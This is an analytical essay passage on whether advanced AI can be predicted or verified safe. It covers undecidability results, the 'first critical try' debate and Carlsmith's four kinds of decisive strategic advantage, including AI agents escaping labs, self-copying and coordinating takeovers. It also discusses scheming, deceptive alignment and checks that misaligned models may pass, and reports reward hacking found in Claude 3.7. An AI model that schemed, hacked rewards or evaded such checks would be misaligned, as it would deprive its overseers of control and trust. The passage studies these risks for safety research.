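Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the amount by which an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, whose papers he cites, calculate it as

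S = Σ P(M|D) × log₂ [P(M|D) / P(M)]

where the sum runs over the observer's hypotheses M. P(M) is the probability the observer gives a hypothesis before making the observation D, and P(M|D) is the probability afterwards.

Suppose you are playing chess against a stranger online, and you think they are equally likely to be a master or a beginner. They make a strange move that raises your probability for "master" to 90%. Your surprise is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If you had already been 99.9% sure they were a master, equally strong evidence would have surprised you by less than a thousandth of a bit, though you would not necessarily have been better at guessing the move.

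Bayesian surprise measures how much you learn about your opponent, not how badly you predict their moves. Someone who already knows Deep Blue's strength may fail to predict most of its moves and still experience almost no Bayesian surprise. The calculation of uncertainty about the next move, in bits, is closer to what the definition describes. Yampolskiy also offers a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. He gives no measurements to support it, and Turing's small program at Manchester was hard to predict even though it wasn't intelligent.

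### Why no checker can judge every program

Other proofs come from the theory of computation and don't depend on how intelligent a system is. They start from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing showed that no procedure can decide this correctly for every program. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then loops for ever if the verdict is that it will stop, and stops if the verdict is that it will run for ever. Either way, the checker is wrong about this program.

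In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to every yes-or-no question about a program's behaviour for which the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. He proved that no procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program. Computer scientists call these questions undecidable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give the example of whether a program ever outputs the letter X. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about how a program is written. For example, Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that anyone can check whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

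In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to harm by asking whether any procedure could decide, for an arbitrary program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm humans.

For any program T and input I, we can write a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I in isolation and, if T stops, runs an instruction called HarmHumans. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops. So if you could always decide whether a program harms people, you could use HaltHarm to decide whether any program stops on a given input, which Turing showed to be impossible. Unlike the reduction from human safety to AI safety, this one runs in the right direction, because it shows that judging harm is at least as hard as the halting problem.

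Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program on any input. Telephones can do this too, and so can office clerks, since the paper quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. The theorem therefore applies to them as well. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, and that people sensibly use their phones anyway. They doubt that a superintelligence would be safe in this practical sense. They may be right, but because the theorem applies equally to phones, the reason for doubt would have to be the superintelligence's abilities and goals.

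Their definition of containment is also stricter than the title suggests. A system counts as containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. Never switching the system on would prevent all harm from it, but would not count as containment under this definition.

### Proving some programs safe

Judging one program does not require a procedure that works for every program. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program which prints "hello" and stops will stop. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are the machines of a given size that write the most marks on a blank tape before stopping. No general procedure can identify them. When they wrote, the record for five-state machines was 4,098 marks after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had determined whether about 40 other machines would ever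 stop. Although the general problem remains undecidable, contributors to an online project, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every remaining five-state case in 2024 and proved that no machine could beat the record.

It can be very hard to tell whether even a single short program is safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproved, is that no such number exists, so the program is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the safe will probably stay shut, but nobody can currently certify that it will.

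People who only want to avoid harm could refuse to run any program they can't certify as safe. HaltHarm contains an explicit instruction to harm humans, so a cautious checker would reject it immediately. That would be a mistake only if T never stops, and then the only loss would be a program that computes forever and never does anything. Linux already uses a checker like this for eBPF extensions, which are small programs that run inside the core of the operating system, and it admits only those the checker can prove safe.

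A hostile programmer can't get a harmful program past a checker that approves only programs it has correctly proved harmless. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a proof that it is harmless and, if it finds one, causes harm by opening a safe. A correct checker can never approve this program, because such a proof would lead the program to open the safe. The program therefore never finds a proof or opens the safe, so the checker has rejected a harmless program.

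One way to test a program for safety is to run it for a fixed number of steps and approve it if nothing bad happens. Pérez-Acle tried this on 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. For the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 32-step test missed 0.2%, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none, because random programs that do harm usually do it early. But a programmer who knows the length of the test can write a program that does harm only after that many steps, and a superintelligence with bad goals could do the same.

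Caution would require people to do without some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle applied a very crude rule to tiny model systems, accepting only those that contained no forbidden operation. The rule accepted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Better methods would accept more. Alfonseca and colleagues think caution would rule out too much if applied to a superintelligence. They say that formal proof works for restricted programs, such as ones that schedule trains, but that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change must take in the state of the world. Nobody has shown how useful a superintelligence would remain under such restrictions, and this can't be determined from the undecidability theorems.

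### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues accept that people cannot judge every possible AI system, and propose designing ones that people can judge. Their main requirement is that the system always halt. An ordinary neural network meets this requirement because it performs a fixed number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, on each input.

Melo and colleagues suggest checking each of a network's outputs as it appears, because checking every possible input in advance is feasible only in principle. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values. For only 300 bits, less than a line of text, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In their proposal, a separate program, the judge, receives the input and the output. If it rejects the output, the system gives a harmless standard answer instead. Nobody has to predict the system's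 outputs, and the method works for any system that always halts, provided that the judge is right.

The guarantee can fail for an AI agent, which runs the same network in a loop and may never stop even though each run is brief. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also propose subtracting a growing time penalty from the agent's reward, so that stopping eventually becomes the best choice. The counter is safer because the penalty works only if the agent is pursuing the reward its designers wrote down, which was the original question.

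Limiting a program's running time makes its safety decidable, but not easy to decide. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that always correctly predicts what programs do within a time limit must, for some programs, run for about as long as the limit. In the worst case, checking a program can't be much faster than running it in a sealed environment. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar conclusion about AI agents with limited memory and time. They show that deciding whether such an agent is safe belongs to a class of problems, called PSPACE-complete, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

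Gumbau Mezquita objects that Melo and colleagues' guarantee covers one fixed system and no longer holds once that system rewrites itself. He proves that no procedure can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether its safety will survive the next change. He notes that this is Rice's theorem applied to self-modification rather than to a fixed program. Caution is therefore again a possible answer, since a system could make only changes that come with a proof of safety. He thinks such restrictions sacrifice generality, and that only a narrow AI could keep a permanent safety certificate.

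Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a program that halts isn't necessarily safe. It could launch a missile and then halt. They say the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

### What would count as harm

In the HaltHarm proof, harm is a single labelled instruction, which real programs don't have. They send messages, move money and turn motors, and whether any of these actions hurts someone depends on what happens next.

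An engineer might prove that a program controlling an insulin pump never delivers more than a certain dose per hour. To prove that it never harms the patient, she would also need a formal definition of harm and a mathematical model of the patient's body, including how it responds to a skipped meal. If the model is wrong, the patient may die even if the proof is flawless. Engineers found the same weakness in proofs about software and aircraft, but a proof that a superintelligence is safe would need a model of nearly everything the system could affect.

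People also disagree about what counts as harm. Franco and Gershenson imagine a program that Alice and Bob agree is safe because it affects neither of them, even though it hurts Eve. They treat danger as at least partly subjective and assume that somebody has supplied a dangerous program to look for. Pérez-Acle warns that his forbidden operation is a specified event and "not a model of harm".

A list of approved tools doesn't avoid the problem. Franco and Gershenson point out that if the list includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, an agent can give it a forbidden program as data. Similarly, they argue, a chatbot with no tools might persuade its user to carry out dangerous instructions, such as committing a crime. They consider this case mathematically equivalent and therefore impossible to verify in general. The equivalence is loose, since people don't reliably do what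 they read, but it shows how hard it would be to write a judge that approved every safe sentence and no dangerous one.

For a real system, the lack of a model and a definition of harm is probably a bigger obstacle than undecidability. A checker can handle undecidability by rejecting anything it can't prove safe, but it can't prove anything about harm without a definition of harm.

### Predicting at a coarser scale

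Yampolskiy also cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find its state after a million steps is to work through all of them. An idealised pendulum is reducible, because a formula directly gives its position at any later time.

Wolfram studied cellular automata, which in their simplest form are rows of cells that are each black or white. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Some of them produce patterns that look random.

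In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether people could predict these systems if they ignored the details. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and looked for a simpler rule that the blocks obeyed. Under rule 146, for example, individual cells form a complicated pattern that seems random. But suppose you divide the row into blocks of three and record only whether each block is entirely black. After every three steps, a block will be entirely black only if it and both its neighbours were entirely black three steps earlier. So a run of five black blocks shrinks to three after three steps, one after six, and none after nine. You can predict this without knowing what any cells outside the run will do.

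Israeli and Goldenfeld found such a simplification for 240 of the 256 rules, though the simplified version was sometimes complex too. They couldn't tell whether they had failed to simplify the other 16 for lack of computing power or for a deeper reason.

Rule 110 can carry out any computation that any computer can, and it was the only one of the 256 rules that anyone had proved irreducible. One of the simplifications Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it is almost trivial. Rule 110 never produces the pattern white-black-white-black-white, though the pattern may be present at the start. You can check this by hand, because five cells depend on only seven cells in the step before, which gives 128 cases. So anyone can prove that rule 110 will never do a certain thing, even though it can run every program and nobody can predict its details by a short cut.

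Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will be irreducible and unpredictable, and that misalignment is therefore inevitable. But Rule 110 shows that an irreducible system can still have predictable properties. Undecidability doesn't make misalignment inevitable either, because a program can be safe without anyone being able to prove it, as the Goldbach program probably is. The paper recommends letting diverse AI agents counterbalance one another, and reports ten debates about ethics that tested how easily models changed their opinions, but these experiments aren't evidence for or against the proof. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, applies similar limits to the predictor, arguing that no algorithmic agent can verify in every case how far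 ahead its own predictions hold.

Physics has more useful examples of coarse prediction than rule 110 does. *Prediction* (2010) describes the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office, each of which becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. People in the office can still be sure that the air won't all rush into one corner.

A superintelligence might not be predictable in this way, for two reasons. First, the molecules' differences average out, whereas a computer's behavior can depend heavily on one small detail, such as a single digit in a password. Second, Israeli and Goldenfeld could accept any simplification that worked, but people who want to be safe from a superintelligence need answers to particular questions. The features they could predict might be as unhelpful as the absence of a pattern of five cells. For an intelligent system, the most useful coarse description is usually its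 goal, as it was with Deep Blue.

People might try to infer the system's goal from its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves a limit on this method for an AI that learns that something about its circumstances has changed, but not exactly how. In the worst case, the AI could interpret the change in any way at all, so its past behaviour doesn't determine which action it will now prefer. The paper also derives bounds on what observers can predict in other cases. This result is closer to the practical problem than the theorems about halting, because developers always have to rely on a system in circumstances different from those in which they observed it.

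## The debate over the first critical try, 2022–2024

People worry most about the change in circumstances that comes when an AI system gains power. Developers can study systems that are too weak to take over, but at some point they may have to rely on one that could, without any record of how such a system behaves.

Yudkowsky made this problem central to *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. His third point is that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He grants that developers can gather all sorts of information beforehand from weaker systems, because people would survive those systems' failures. But nobody would be left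 to learn from a failure at the dangerous level. He thinks most of the danger comes from having no second try. He expects that if people could go back four years after every disaster and try again, they would find out within a century which ideas worked.

Yudkowsky asks for much less than Yampolskiy's zero-failure standard. He says alignment is possible in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He would accept a powerful and useful system if its chance of killing more than a billion people were slightly below 50%, because he thinks current methods are nowhere near achieving even that.

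He doesn't think people can solve the problem by waiting, either. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. In his view, people face both a deadline and a limit of one try, and either constraint alone would make the challenge very dangerous by historical standards.

### What people can learn beforehand

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted that people have to succeed on the first critical try, but objected that Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano thought that solving a scientific problem without experiments would be incredibly hard, but that alignment researchers could do plenty of them. For example, they could build small models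 of alignment failures, or try to meet standards for understanding a network's internal workings that nobody can meet yet.

Yudkowsky says in his third point that people can learn from weaker systems, so the objection isn't quite fair to that passage. It applies better to people who think "you only get one try" means trying without any practice. A surgeon who has rehearsed an operation a hundred times on models still has a first patient, but that patient is much safer than if the surgeon had never rehearsed.

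Christiano had a different worry about learning. People usually fix a technology because its failures force them to, but a company can build a valuable AI product without having solved alignment, so developers could keep going until it was too late. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions but not so much harder for scientists. In the discussion of his post, he estimated the risk of losing control through misaligned AI at around 20%.

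Matthew Barnett raised a related objection in 2024 to *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a report from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. The full report said that people must give a powerful AI an aligned objective, and get the AI to adopt it, on the first try. Barnett replied that AI systems were already fairly general and still far too weak to disempower anyone, so people would probably make many attempts at aligning general systems before one became dangerous. He thought "last try" would be a better name if "first try" just means the last system people build before losing power. He added that the try might not be humanity's, because AI would probably do much of the research behind that system.

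The phrase could also mean that people can't reverse a decision to use AI widely. Barnett agreed that they probably couldn't, but said the same is true of electricity and the internet.

Renaming the "first critical try" the "last try" is a useful correction because it reminds people how many attempts come earlier, but the new name isn't quite accurate. Only a failed try would be the last, since people who survive the first system that could overpower them may go on to build more. The change also leaves the main difficulty in place, because the hundredth general system that people align could still be the first able to defeat them.

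### When a try is critical

Carlsmith, who had sometimes found the phrase "first critical try" confusing, tried to clarify it in 2024. He began with the example of drinking from a bottle of water. When you take a sip, you assume the water doesn't contain a deadly poison. If you are wrong, you will die and can't learn from the mistake, so the sip is a critical try with respect to that assumption. You drink anyway because poison is very unlikely.

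Anyone who wants to avoid a failure forever must avoid it the first time. For example, if you never want to get an upset stomach from bottled water, your first bottle has to be harmless, and so does every later one. The general claim is true by definition and doesn't show how hard the failure is to avoid.

Carlsmith then imagines a small, novel science experiment near a supervolcano. If the experiment set off an eruption that killed everyone, nobody could learn from it. But if the evidence suggested that this was extremely unlikely, the experiment might still be reasonable. So the single-failure claim is a reason for alarm only if there is also reason to think that failure is fairly likely.

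Suppose the evidence about the volcano were worse and left a 10% chance of an eruption. Going ahead would be reckless, but surviving might not take any special skill, because the volcano might be stable enough that every way of doing the experiment was safe. The physicists at Los Alamos were in this position, since the nitrogen in the air either could sustain a runaway reaction or couldn't, however carefully they built the bomb. Carlsmith thinks some attempts at alignment may be similar. Developers may be unsure whether a system is scheming, which means pretending to be aligned to gain power later. They may not need to know how to prevent scheming, because ordinary training might never produce it, but relying on that without good evidence would be a gamble.

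People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, and Carlsmith's example is the moon landing. Engineers usually manage this by practicing in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones, until they know enough to be confident. Developers can also learn from AI failures that fall short of catastrophe, such as a failed takeover attempt that they catch. Carlsmith thinks the core of the worry about first critical tries is that this kind of practice won't be good enough for AI. Someone could accept everything in Yudkowsky's third point and still reject this claim.

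Carlsmith uses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to say when the first critical try happens. Until an AI has such an advantage, people are safe even if its motives are bad, because it would fail if it tried to take over. The first critical try comes when an AI first has this advantage and people's safety depends on its choosing not to try.

Developers may not notice when the first critical try comes, because the probability that a takeover attempt would succeed might rise from one system to the next without any obvious threshold. Developers who rely on a claim that their system *couldn't* take over are also making a critical try, because a mistake about its abilities would be as dangerous as a mistake about its motives.

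### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage by how many AI agents have to misbehave and whether they have to work together. Roughly, he counts AI systems as one agent if they have a common origin and pursue the same result in the world. A thousand copies of a model that all pursue the same future are one agent, but they are a thousand agents if each copy's goals concern only what happens to itself. Models from different companies are separate agents, even if their goals happen to be similar.

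In a unilateral takeover, one agent could take over without help from any other, so disaster would require only that agent to try. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any agent from reaching this position by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. That would mean spreading power widely, including power from AI, and steadily improving defensive technology. This would be difficult if one system could improve or copy itself very quickly, or started far ahead of its rivals.

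In the coordination case, no single AI agent could take over, but a group of them could, and they are able to coordinate. Disaster requires every member of the group to try to take over and to work with the others. Carlsmith expects this kind of advantage to be harder to prevent, because people may need powerful AI agents to restrain other powerful AI agents. For example, they might need one superintelligence to defend computers against another, and the two together might be stronger than everyone else.

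People could depend less on AI agents for protection by using AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own, or ordinary technology whose properties people can verify. They could also try to prevent the agents from coordinating. Agents that restrain each other don't automatically have a private way to plan together, so Carlsmith thinks blocking coordination could be an important defence against systems that are only somewhat superhuman. He doubts it would work against highly superintelligent ones. Yudkowsky, who is more pessimistic, thinks twenty superintelligences would naturally cooperate with each other and leave people out.

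In **short-term correlation**, several agents seek power within a short period, without any agreement, and people can't deal with all of them at once. It would be an unlikely coincidence for them all to act at the same moment, but it is easier to imagine over days or weeks, because one event might give many agents the same reason to act. A war or natural disaster, for example, could make attempts to grab power more likely to succeed. One agent's open rebellion could also encourage others to join in, either to share the gains or because they expected to be worse off if it failed. Carlsmith thinks short-term correlation is even harder to rule out than a coordination advantage, since agents that can't communicate may still respond to the same event.

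In long-term correlation, the attempts are spread over a long period, but people never fully recover from one before the next. In Carlsmith's example, an agent escapes from a laboratory in one country and starts copying itself, and later an unrelated agent does the same elsewhere. Long-term correlation is easier to prevent because people have more time to notice and undo each attempt. But if they still couldn't do so, their position would be worse, because a much smaller coincidence would be enough to defeat them.

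A rough calculation shows how much the speed of recovery matters. Suppose such attempts happen at random, once a year on average, and people can handle one at a time but not two. If they need six months to recover from each attempt, the chance that another begins before they finish is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. If they need only a week, it is about 2%. The attempt rate and recovery times are invented, and the calculation ignores wars and other events that would cause several attempts close together.

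The popular picture of a superintelligence that fails once and ends the world fits only the unilateral kind. The other three require several agents to go wrong, which makes disaster less likely if they go wrong for unrelated reasons. Suppose a takeover needs ten agents, each with a 10% chance of being willing to take part. If those chances are independent, all ten will be willing only once in 10 billion cases. But if one company trained all ten the same way, a single flaw in the training might make all of them willing, and the chance could be close to 10%. People might reasonably call this common-cause failure one failure, though it would be a failure of a training method that affected many systems.

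Christiano doubted that the scenario of one AI system overpowering humanity was realistic. He said that a single failure would quickly lead to doom if somebody magically handed people an extraordinarily powerful AI and they failed to align it. But he expected that by the time any system could overpower people so decisively, other AI systems would already have either greatly advanced human research or killed people in "more boring ways". Since people die in the second case, his argument works better as an objection to the single-system scenario than as a reason to feel safe.

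Carlsmith also points out that groups of people may already have something like a coordination or correlation advantage over everyone else. No one could take over the world alone, but an army can often overthrow its own government. Most citizens don't worry about this every day, and he suggests asking how much of their comfort comes from soldiers' good motives and how much from other restraints that might not apply to AI.

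A reader of Carlsmith's analysis argued that people might lose control before any AI had a decisive advantage. As AI improved, competition might favour organisations that gave people less and less say in decisions. People could then be unwilling to stop a harmful process even if they were still able to. No moment in this scenario has to look like a critical try, which makes it hard to prepare for one.

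### The disagreement about transfer

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Carlsmith agree that people would not recover from a successful AI takeover, and that people can learn something from weaker systems first. They disagree most about how far lessons from weaker systems in safe conditions hold for stronger ones in dangerous conditions.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had touched on this years earlier. Christiano suggested they might at least agree that the question of which parts of the problem would be hard was empirical. Yudkowsky (2016) replied that he was nervous about whether anyone could test their disagreement "before the mission-critical stage". A simple learning system might behave badly where a better one would not, or its good behavior might not last.

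A toy model shows why so much depends on this. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. Suppose that a system can have two kinds of flaw, and that either would cause a catastrophe at the first critical try. Some flaws appear in safe tests. The chance that the system has one starts at 0.5, and developers halve it in each of five rounds of testing and repair, so it falls to

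0.5 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.0156

Other flaws appear only when takeover is possible. The chance that the system has one of these is b, and testing doesn't change it. If the two kinds are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − 0.0156) × (1 − b)

If b is 0.2, the total risk is about 21%. If b is 0.01, it is about 2.5%.

Five rounds of testing help a great deal in both cases, since the risks before any testing would have been 60% and about 50%. But another five rounds would only reduce the first risk from 21% to 20%, while cutting the second from 2.5% to about 1%. The developers couldn't tell from their tests which case they were in, because the results would look the same whatever b was.

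The assumption that testing leaves b unchanged is the most pessimistic one. If lessons from the safe flaws carried over a little, so that each round also removed a tenth of b, b would fall from 0.2 to about 0.12 and the total risk would be about 13%. If each round instead halved b, the total risk would be about 2%. Christiano thinks something closer to this is possible, while Yudkowsky expects b to be large and testing to barely reduce it.

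### Reasons to expect poor transfer

Yudkowsky's basic reason is that developers can't train a system on the failures that matter most. When a weak model makes a mistake, they can mark it as bad and adjust the model, but they can't do this after a mistake that kills them. Whatever good behaviour the system learns in safe conditions therefore has to carry over, without further training, to conditions that are new to it.

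Some problems may not exist until an AI system is powerful enough to defeat its creators. A weaker system has no realistic chance of doing so, so it never has to decide whether to try. Developers can simulate that choice in a test, but Yudkowsky expects that training a system to behave well there would produce only a shallow patch. Developers would also have no experience running a system that could defeat them.

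He also argues from the order in which the problems of superintelligence appear. One of them is that a system might deliberately look more aligned than it is. If you know nothing else about when this problem arises, you might guess that it comes after about half of the others. The rest would then first appear in systems that might already be deceiving their developers.

Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. Once they solve it, he wrote, they can go on to study the later problems, and if they fail, they die and the later problems make no difference. This is a good answer to the argument about order, but it depends on a solution for deception that works on systems more capable than any it was tested on. In the toy model, undetected deception is one of the flaws that belong in b.

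Yudkowsky also expects capabilities to jump, and he compares AI with the human species. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and for most of human history people's desires served that result fairly well. Then people developed a great deal of technology in a short time, including contraception, and their desires no longer did so. He fears that if an AI's abilities grew suddenly, many of the conditions its alignment relied on could fail at about the same time.

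### Reasons to expect good transfer

Christiano finds the comparison with natural selection weak because developers can deliberately shape how a model learns. He prefers to compare training with animal breeding. He thinks a breeding programme that selected people for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would probably produce those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of the friendly people then kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities. Nobody has tried this, and it depends on the breeders being able to recognise real friendliness.

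He also sees no need for a big leap from weak systems to strong ones. Developers can keep training and checking their models as they go, so each model would be only slightly more capable than the last. He doubts that a system could hide great abilities for long, since training constantly rewards impressive work and would select against systems that held back. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* traces part of the dispute to this expectation that progress will be gradual and fairly predictable, with many companies using each advance before the next one builds on it.

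Gradual progress would help a lot with flaws that get worse as systems improve. If a model's habit of cheating on tests grew a little with each version, developers could measure it and track the trend. But a system's best choice can change suddenly even if its ability grows smoothly. A dishonest employee who slowly gains access to a company's accounts may steal nothing for ten years and then take everything at once. Developers would be more likely to get a warning if some systems were impatient and tried to take over when they were likely to fail.

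Christiano expects that once AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they can also greatly speed up alignment research. He thinks people could check much of this work, because in nearly every field verifying a good idea is much easier than coming up with one. Some of his readers disagreed. One mentioned a supposed proof of the four-colour theorem that mathematicians generally accepted for eleven years before someone found the error. That error was accidental, but a misaligned system might introduce errors on purpose.

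The value of b could also be small because bad goals are uncommon. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin that there is no especially compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically different goals by default. He thinks the existing arguments make that outcome plausible enough to justify a lot of work on prevention. Barnett also argued that a system with unusual goals might pursue them through trade and the law, as most people do. This argument is less convincing for a system with a decisive advantage, which would have little reason to bargain.

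One of Christiano's readers suggested a middle position: even the best possible experiments might prevent only the embarrassing failures and leave others that nobody could have prepared for. The danger would then depend on how often those remaining failures occurred and how long people had to keep running dangerous systems.

### Catching and correcting misalignment

If people can't be sure of aligning a system on the first attempt, they might still catch their mistakes before the system becomes dangerous. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay presented as personal opinion on the AI company Anthropic's research blog, recommends this approach for early AGI, meaning systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters.

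Developers would first use existing methods to train a model to be helpful and honest. They would then look for signs of misalignment in several largely independent ways, such as examining the model's internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for its cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and change the method. They would repeat this until the warning signs stopped, then release the model and keep monitoring it. If attempts kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain as well as they could why alignment seemed so hard.

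Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7 and found signs of reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly. Developers then changed the training and partly fixed the problem.

The plan assumes that a good result is likely after a fairly small number of attempts, and that a model that then passes every check is very probably aligned. Anthropic supports this by observing that there have been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. That was encouraging evidence about the models of early 2025, but it is weaker than it sounds, because a flaw that no test could reveal would not appear in the record until it caused harm, and some models can recognise when people are testing them.

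The essay acknowledges that repetition can weaken the checks. If developers keep changing a model until it passes, they may select one that is misaligned in a way the checks miss. Yudkowsky had similarly argued that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly rewards better thoughts and partly rewards thoughts that are harder to detect.

In another invented example, developers run six independent checks on each model and start over until one passes them all. Aligned models always pass, but each check misses half of all misaligned models, so one misaligned model in 64 passes all six. If half of the developers' attempts produce an aligned model, they will need about two attempts on average, and the model that passes will have a 1.5% chance of being misaligned. That chance rises to 61% if only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, and they will need about 39 attempts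 on average.

The checks are equally good in both cases, but the difficulty of alignment differs, and the number of attempts is evidence of that difficulty. A laboratory that succeeds on its second attempt therefore has much more reason for confidence than one that succeeds on its fortieth. Shared causes would make both results worse.

Anthropic proposes asking researchers to build deliberately misaligned models and see whether any pass its safety checks. If one does, the checks need improvement. If none does, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because there are many possible misaligned models the researchers didn't build. The essay accepts that this approach largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety, and says the depth of understanding will probably be closer to that of machine learning today than to that of aerospace engineering.

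The essay also limits its claims to early AGI. According to the essay, existing alignment methods will probably become less reliable, and the checks easier to evade, once systems are much better than people at reasoning. The hope is that by then, aligned systems of about human ability will be doing much of the safety research. Developers would still have to decide whether methods that those systems had invented and tested on weaker models would work on a superintelligence.

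## How predictable AI models have proved, 2020–2026

Developers who hope to learn about a superintelligence from weaker models need results from small models to hold for larger ones. Researchers have tested this many times since 2020, mostly on language models. They have been able to forecast a model's overall performance well, its particular abilities less well, and its individual answers less well still. They have had the most trouble predicting how a model will behave in untested conditions.

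### Overall performance

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one, in a huge collection of text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Binz and colleagues used the same score for Centaur. Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use bigger models, more text or more computing power. They followed these trends over more than seven orders of magnitude.

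OpenAI used such a curve to forecast the loss of its model GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula as

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power used in training and c is the loss that would remain however much of it the developers bought. OpenAI found the constants by fitting the curve to smaller models, which used "at most 10,000x less compute". It made the forecast shortly after training began, without looking at any partial results, and reported that it was highly accurate.

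A small error in the fitted curve causes larger forecast errors the further the curve is extended. If the fitted exponent b is −0.05, the curve predicts that 10 times as much computing power will cut the removable part of the loss to 89% of its starting value, and that 10,000 times as much will cut it to 63%. If b is really −0.06, the first forecast is about 2% too high and the second is nearly 10% too high. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that a change in the training data or method can change the curve itself.

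Recent forecasts that extrapolate less far have been very accurate. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters, including some trained on new mixtures of text, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and found it held for models up to 20 times larger. The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) forecast the loss of five particle-physics models to within 1%, even though the largest used 113 times as much computing power as any model in the fit.

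*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable in small models. Before training, developers choose settings such as how fast the model learns, and small models are very sensitive to them. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. They saw a rough one with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256. So the law describes well-tuned models, and even for those, they warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

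After this first stage, developers usually train a model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate on maths problems during the first 50,000 hours of processor time. The curve closely predicted the rate up to 100,000 hours. This extrapolation was shorter than OpenAI's, stayed within a single training run, and worked only for stable training methods. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's loss before reinforcement learning also strongly predicted its performance afterwards.

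Developers can forecast a model's loss without predicting the steps that lead to it, because they know what training aims at, just as Deep Blue's opponents knew that it was trying to win. But even an excellent forecast may give them no warning of a dangerous ability, because loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens and the ability may affect very few of them. Suppose that knowing how to break into a certain kind of computer matters for one token in a million, and that a larger model's probability of getting those tokens right rises from 1% to 90%. Its average loss falls by only 0.0000045. If the total loss is about 2, a forecast with an error of 0.15% is off by 0.003, more than 600 times the change caused by the new ability.

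### Particular abilities

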